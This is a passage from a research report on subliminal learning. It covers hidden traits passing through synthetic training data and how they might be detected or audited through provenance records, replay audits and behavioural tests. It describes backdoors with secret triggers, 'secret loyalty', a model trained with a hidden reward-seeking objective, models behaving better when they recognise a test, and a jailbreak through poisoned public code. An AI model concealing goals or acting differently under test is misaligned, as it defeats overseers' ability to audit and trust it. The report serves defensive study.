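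The finding that the trait's appearance depends on the prompt has held up better. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained student models on step-by-step reasoning. They found little trace of the trait when they asked ordinary questions, but it was stronger when the questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Such a trait might therefore seldom appear in use, but a developer could also miss it by testing the student with the wrong prompt.

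### Other models and other teachers

Subliminal learning also varies from model to model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma, and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Even in Qwen, when the teacher was prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers, the student named that animal less often than the control did. Nobody has explained why Ministral is almost unaffected, so developers can't yet choose or train a model to have the same resistance.

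A developer who buys data usually has a different model from the seller, so transfer between models matters most for certification. Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. Pythia exists in several versions, some with different starting parameters and some trained on the same text in a different order. The team trained thousands of students on filtered numbers and counted those whose preference for the target animal was higher than in *every* control student:

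| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last figure is small but more than three times what chance would plausibly produce. So a shared starting point makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't necessary for it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only models that share a starting point.

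The medians are low enough that a buyer might ignore them, but the largest gain among Pythia models that shared neither was 61 points. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. A developer would probably notice the damage and discard the model.

But when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, as is common in distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The students wrote the training text themselves, and the team screened it for "bear" and related words. An inspector who read only the text would have missed the probabilities that carried the preference.

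Andrew Draganov and co-authors transferred preferences between model families through filtered but otherwise ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues note that some associations with those preferences remained after the filtering, so a better filter might have caught them.

### Looking for the signal in the data

In one test, comparing examples statistically instead of reading them did only slightly better than guessing at detecting a hidden trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model prompted to love pandas from numbers written by the same model without the prompt. Given one sequence of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

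That is useless for judging a single sequence, but it might be enough to judge a whole dataset. On 10,000 new sequences of each kind, guessing would score within about 0.8 percentage points of 50% in 95% of tests, so a score of 53% would be strong evidence that the two datasets differ. But the inspector would need a matching dataset from the same model without the trait, and would learn only that the datasets differ, not why. Any harmless change to the teacher's prompt could also produce a difference.

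Where the signal sits in the data seems to vary too. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but 5% to 36% in OLMo. Other teams had tested larger models and found that similar changes removed most of the effect. A check of number frequencies could therefore work for one teacher and miss most of the signal from another.

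A more direct approach, *data attribution*, estimates how much each training example pushed a model towards a chosen answer, such as "dog". The basic version compares the parameter change an example causes with the change that would make that answer more likely, and gives the example a high score if the two point the same way. The method doesn't depend on what the example means, so it could work when reading the data doesn't reveal a hidden trait.

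Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three versions of data attribution on three models with three animals each. With the best version, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the top-scoring 10% of tokens reproduced the whole preference for dogs, and removing the top-scoring examples reduced it sharply. The scores were much less informative for elephants in the same model.

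Removing whole examples generally worked less well than masking individual tokens, probably because the signal is spread thinly over many examples. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the best method's ranking of whole examples was statistically indistinguishable from a random ranking. The two simpler methods showed no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

Attribution also requires the inspector to choose which trait to look for. Searching for the wrong one may turn up nothing, and even a nearly correct guess can mislead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes shifts more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues' wolf students often named the wolverine, which a simple search for the animal's name can misclassify.

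Hu and co-authors, cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for a prompt that could have produced the data. This is closer to what an inspector needs, but failing to find a suspicious prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

A teacher model may be able to pass on hidden traits without writing the data. According to Weckbecker and colleagues, Magistrali and co-authors showed in 2026 that a model can do this through labels that only mark which of two answers is better. A model judge that filters synthetic data makes similar choices, so the filter could also be a source of hidden traits. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately construct data that carries hidden traits.

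### Finding a trait without naming it

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, uses the differences between several datasets from the same teacher, so it doesn't require a guess about the trait. A dataset of news summaries and a dataset of mathematics problems teach different skills, but if the teacher has a hidden trait, both should push a student towards it by about the same amount.

The team trains a separate copy of the same model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters. It then looks for the direction in which all the copies moved most consistently:

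$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

$\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, and the matrix $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In an invented example with three datasets, the copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 4 and 6 along the direction of a useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average points mostly toward the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives $1/0.02 = 50$ for the trait and $4/2.67 = 1.5$ for the skill, so the result points almost entirely toward the trait.

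Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the student eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. Amplifying it several-fold made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as ones about capital cities, so an inspector could identify the trait without knowing what to ask. The amplified model also named the animal when asked for its *least* favourite, which fits the suspicion that what students acquire is partly a tendency to mention the animal.

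The method returns a direction whether or not the data carries a trait. Someone then has to amplify that direction and interpret the result, so Egan and colleagues describe the method as a screening procedure. If amplification reveals nothing, they could certify only that the teacher passed on no trait that is both consistent across the tested tasks and unrelated to the skills those tasks require. The method might miss a trait that appears only under particular conditions, and the team didn't test any such traits.

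All the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with LoRA at rank 8, and every trait was an animal preference that the same prompt induced across all the tasks. An inspector would also need several varied datasets from one teacher and would have to train a student on them, which makes the inspection a test of what the data does to a model.

### An experiment at pretraining scale

Both sides of the argument accept that a model can acquire a trait from data that shows no sign of it, at least when teacher and student start from the same model. They also agree that the strength of the effect depends on the trait, the model, the training settings and the prompt. None of the proposed data checks works reliably across models, so passing them isn't good evidence that the data carries no hidden traits.

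Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider it too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably, while Egan and colleagues treat it as a general property of distillation. Neither view has been tested on training a new model from scratch, the use of synthetic data that matters most for the data wall. Such a model starts from random parameters and normally shares no starting point with its teacher. Tang and colleagues used students from different stages of pretraining, but those students had learned only from ordinary text before the experiment.

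In experiments with number sequences, student and teacher models taken from early in pretraining showed little transfer of traits, but transfer increased sharply for models taken from later. A new model might therefore not pick up a trait from its synthetic text at first, but begin to do so partway through training.

To find out, researchers could prepare two copies of a teacher model that differ only in one trait and have both rewrite the same web pages. After filtering out every visible reference to the trait, they would train new models, the students, from scratch on mixtures with 30% rewritten text, the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Training three students per teacher at each of three sizes (1, 3 and 10 billion parameters), with 20 tokens per parameter, would take about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 14% of Chinchilla's training computation, plus the computation for rewriting.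 In a few extra runs, the smallest students could start from the same initial parameters as the teacher, to check that the experiment can detect the effect where theory most strongly predicts it. Animal preferences would be a convenient first trait, but the experiment should also include one that matters, such as a tendency to flatter users.

If the two groups of ordinary students behave alike at every size, but the students with the teacher's starting parameters don't, developers could worry mainly about fine-tuning a model on text from a closely related one. If the ordinary groups differ, and the difference persists after the usual post-training, a trait in one widely used teacher could spread to every model pretrained on its text.

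## Can records of origin and tests of the trained model certify what inspection cannot?

A developer who can't find a hidden trait by reading the data can instead trace the data's origin, or train a student model on the data and test how the student behaves. Origin matters because a trait of this kind comes from a model that wrote or selected the text. Gisler and colleagues, whose student models came to prefer dolphins after training on faithful paraphrases, suggest tracking provenance and testing the teacher model directly, though they tried neither.

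### What a useful record contains

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, recommends that developers record which model generated each synthetic example, and the address and date of each web page they collect. The record also needs the model's prompt. The owl-loving teacher was an ordinary model with a prompt, so without the prompt, the record would have listed a harmless model. The record should also include the source text, the filters, and any model that judged the examples, since a judge's biases affect which examples it accepts.

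The record of origin should also name the teacher's base model, because traits pass most easily between models with the same starting point. Banerjee and Aarne state that subliminal learning works only between such models, but Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can also work between unrelated ones. Choosing a teacher with a different base therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

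Developers can protect such records with *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A developer can publish the hash of a dataset while keeping the dataset secret, and an auditor who later receives the files can check that they match the published hash. For a large dataset, the program hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. The developer can then prove that a document belongs to a dataset of 260 million documents by supplying only 28 other hashes.

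In a *signed log*, each entry contains the digital signature of whoever wrote it and the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But a company can still sign a false entry, so a signed log mainly shows who is responsible for a claim and that nobody has edited it since.

Most public records fall well short of this. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets uploaders name the base model but neither requires this nor checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

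When records are missing, a model's parameters can provide some evidence of its origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test that compares the parameters of two models. On small benchmarks, the test separated a model's descendants from unrelated models without error. It could check a claim that a teacher and student have different base models, but it can't identify which model generated the training data, because it counts a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher.

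Other tests check the student's text for traces of the teacher. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the teacher's text carried a *watermark*, a deliberate statistical preference for certain tokens. Students trained on that text picked up the preference, and a detector flagged about 80% of their texts, compared with 1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. The detector needs the teacher's parameters, so it works only if the teacher's owner takes part. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) instead uses grammatical patterns, which students also tend to copy.

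### Proof of training data

A true record of a dataset is of little use if the developer trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a model was trained on the recorded data. The paper calls this *proof of training data*, although the checks are statistical tests, not mathematical proofs.

Before training, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to seed every random choice, including the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset would change both, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model.

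During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the checker the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints. The checker then runs three kinds of test.

The first measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints. An unusually large jump suggests that something undeclared happened there.

The second uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the checker calculates

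$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$, then slowly decline. If it doesn't jump, the developer probably never used the document. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the training computation.

The last test is to repeat part of the training. The checker starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This test is the most reliable but takes the most computation, so the checker can apply it to only a few segments.

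Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 18 segments of training. The tests caught transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts that claimed data the model had never trained on. Secretly added data was harder to detect, because the memory test requires the checker to know which documents to test. But adding 5% undeclared computer code to one segment produced a visible jump in the parameters, and repeating that segment confirmed it.

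Two runs on the same data and ordinary hardware never end with exactly the same parameters, so the checker has to tolerate small differences and can miss the addition of a few documents. Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors for this reason. This is a serious gap, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in Anthropic's experiments. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes and nobody can hash that data in advance.

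### Replaying a run exactly

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) closed much of the gap by removing the tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and different chips use different orders. The team, from the company Gensyn, wrote software that makes every chip use the same order. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a home computer and should get exactly the same hash, whereas a single undeclared document in the training data would change it.

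Someone still has to repeat the step that included the harmful documents. The run had 80,957 steps, most with 4.7 million tokens, so 250 harmful documents of 1,000 tokens each would easily fit into one. Volunteers would have to repeat about 76,900 randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of checking that step, which is nearly as much work as training the model again.

Exactness also slows training. Donaghy and colleagues report that exact training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, but that comparison leaves out the time spent on hashing. With hashing on, as in the real run, their measurements imply a factor of 6.7. The model's final loss was also about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary version trained on the same data, because the team used less precise arithmetic to save time.

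Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply the same idea to a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider hashes its state at every step and hands over a sealed list of hashes. Only then does the auditor choose at random which steps to repeat. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor checks $s$ of them directly, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}.$$

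Checking 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding a false step if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. Finding a single false step with 90% probability takes 180 checks.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a false step by focusing checks on steps where the loss or the parameters changed unusually. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at some steps, this cut audit time by 49% or 67%. When the provider had skipped updates, those steps didn't stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. The savings also assume that the auditor knows roughly how many false steps to expect, which a real auditor wouldn't.

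### Why a true record doesn't prove safety

Xia and colleagues also simulated a provider that honestly declared harmful data and trained on it exactly as stated. The audit caught this 0% of the time, and it isn't meant to catch it, because nothing in the record is false.

The audit described by Donaghy and colleagues can make an auditor certain which documents a model trained on, but not which biases it may have learned from them. Experiments on subliminal learning have shown that people can read such documents without recognising what a model would learn from them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases, but they overstate what it can do when they say an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

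Suppose company A's model has a slight tendency to flatter users. The model rewrites web pages, and company B deletes anything that looks like flattery from the rewritten pages and trains its own model on the rest. B's model then writes a million correct worked solutions to math problems, and company C trains a model on those. C receives a complete and truthful record that lists B's model, its prompts, the filters and the hash of every file.

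C can see from the record that it should examine B's model. If B's model flatters users only in conversations about their personal lives, and C tests it on mathematics, C will find nothing wrong. A more careful buyer would also ask for the record behind B's model, which leads to A. A may refuse to share its records, or may have trained on unlabelled web pages written by other models. At each stage, judging whether the data is safe requires judging the model before it, so at some point somebody has to test a model.

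It isn't known how much of the tendency would survive two transfers, and Gisler and colleagues regard the weakening of traits along the way as an open question. The tendency would be more likely to survive if all three companies started from the same public base model than if each had trained its own. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a worse version, in which a compromised model writes training data that passes a *secret loyalty* (a hidden disposition to serve an attacker) to its successors.

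The record is still worth having. If someone discovers the flattery in A's model a year later, B and C can find out within hours that they are affected and which files to remove. Without records, they might never make the connection. Testing one teacher thoroughly also takes less work than testing every dataset it writes. Records can help against deliberate attacks too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, hoping developers would train on it. He later used it to bypass the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A record of source addresses would let a developer remove such text once somebody reported it.

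### How often audits find a planted trait

Testing the student model avoids the question of who wrote its data, which might not matter if the model behaves well. But it is hard to know how far to trust good behaviour in a test. The best evidence comes from exercises in which one group of researchers plants a trait in a model and another tries to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed the programs scoring its answers would reward. They used synthetic documents to teach it what those programs supposedly rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, without access to its parameters or training data, did not.

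That is encouraging for a developer examining its own model but discouraging for an outside buyer, who is usually in the fourth team's position. The successful teams also knew they were taking part in an audit exercise, and they could search the training data for explanations of what they saw. The hidden traits that matter most for synthetic data might not be detectable in that data.

Automated audits did worse on the same model. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and that combining findings from many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. If three audits each had a 42% chance of success and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 80%. But if the audits of A's, B's and C's models all used the same questions, they would probably miss the same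 things, so the chance for the chain could be much closer to 42%.

How the trait got into the model also affects how hard the model is to audit. In *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, models that learned their behaviour from examples of it were harder to audit than those that learned it from documents describing it. Subliminal learning involves neither descriptions nor visible examples of the trait, so these success rates may not apply to it.

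### What a clean result means

If a student model answers 3,000 test questions without misbehaving, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.1% on questions drawn from the same source. That bound does not extend to other subjects or system prompts. Egan and colleagues' student models, for instance, showed the trait clearly only in response to some kinds of question, and Dixit's broad safety benchmarks missed a difference that one targeted scenario revealed.

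An attacker can make the test nearly useless by planting a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in its input. A trigger of eight random lower-case letters could be any of about 209 billion strings. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to find even basic backdoors. They have more hope for methods that examine the model's internal workings, but warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to evade those too.

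Models can also distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and co-authors reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of each, could identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, Bronson Schoen and co-authors found that models took fewer covert actions when they classified their situation as a test. A student model with a bad disposition could therefore behave well in the test and badly afterwards, even if no one had trained it to hide that disposition.

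This problem is probably less serious for preferences the student has no reason to conceal. A student that likes dolphins will say so if asked. For such preferences, comparing the student with a control trained on another teacher's data is a fairly strong test, provided the tester thinks of the right question.

### Objections about cost and secrecy

Developers object that all this takes time and money. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend slow down engineers, and that storing a full snapshot at every training step would create a serious storage problem. For a model the size of Chinchilla, a snapshot that includes the optimiser's working memory takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes, so saving one at every step of a 350,000-step run would require about 290,000 terabytes.

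But some parts of the system add much more overhead than others. Xia and colleagues found that hashing the state and recording it added less than 1% to training time. Making the arithmetic repeatable accounted for most of the extra time, which totaled 13% to 50% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, as Donaghy and colleagues did, takes a hundredth of the storage needed to save one at every step. A developer could therefore record the origin of synthetic data and the hashes of its files with little overhead, and reserve exact replay for small models or important stages of training.

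The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Choi and colleagues' method gives the checker the training data, parameters and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, with the developer sharing only hashes beforehand. They leave the details to future work.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a checker verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long and each step depends on the last. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving the whole process for a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. In its method, the developer instead commits to a finished model, the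 auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's result on those texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations covered by the proof took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. The proof shows that the developer didn't swap in a better-behaved model for the test, but it doesn't show what the model was trained on.

*ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a model is linked to a claimed dataset without proving every training step. All such schemes need the developer to commit to its data at the start because, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), statistical tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether it trained on a particular record.

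### What the law asks for

Legal disclosure requirements are much less detailed than any of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, developers state whether they used AI-generated data to train the model, what kind of data it was, and which models on the market generated it. They also give some information about any other models that generated it, including their own.

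The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training data that includes whether they used synthetic data generation. They may explain why they needed it, but they don't have to name the teacher model. The statute sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

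In the chain of three companies, C's European summary would have to name B's model, and B's would have to name A's, in each case only if the named model was on the market. A regulator could in principle follow the chain from these public documents. The Californian summaries could all be complete without revealing any link. Neither law requires the prompts, the filters, a hash of the data or any test for inherited traits, so a developer could comply with both and still not know whether its data is safe.

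No established technical standard appears to provide a way to certify that a synthetic dataset is free of a teacher model's hidden traits. The international ISO/IEC 5259 series covers how to measure and manage data quality for machine learning in general, but it doesn't provide this certification. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST, the US standards institute, write voluntary guidance on protecting models and their data from tampering. They also say that researchers still have to work out how a data seller could credibly assure a buyer of the data's integrity.
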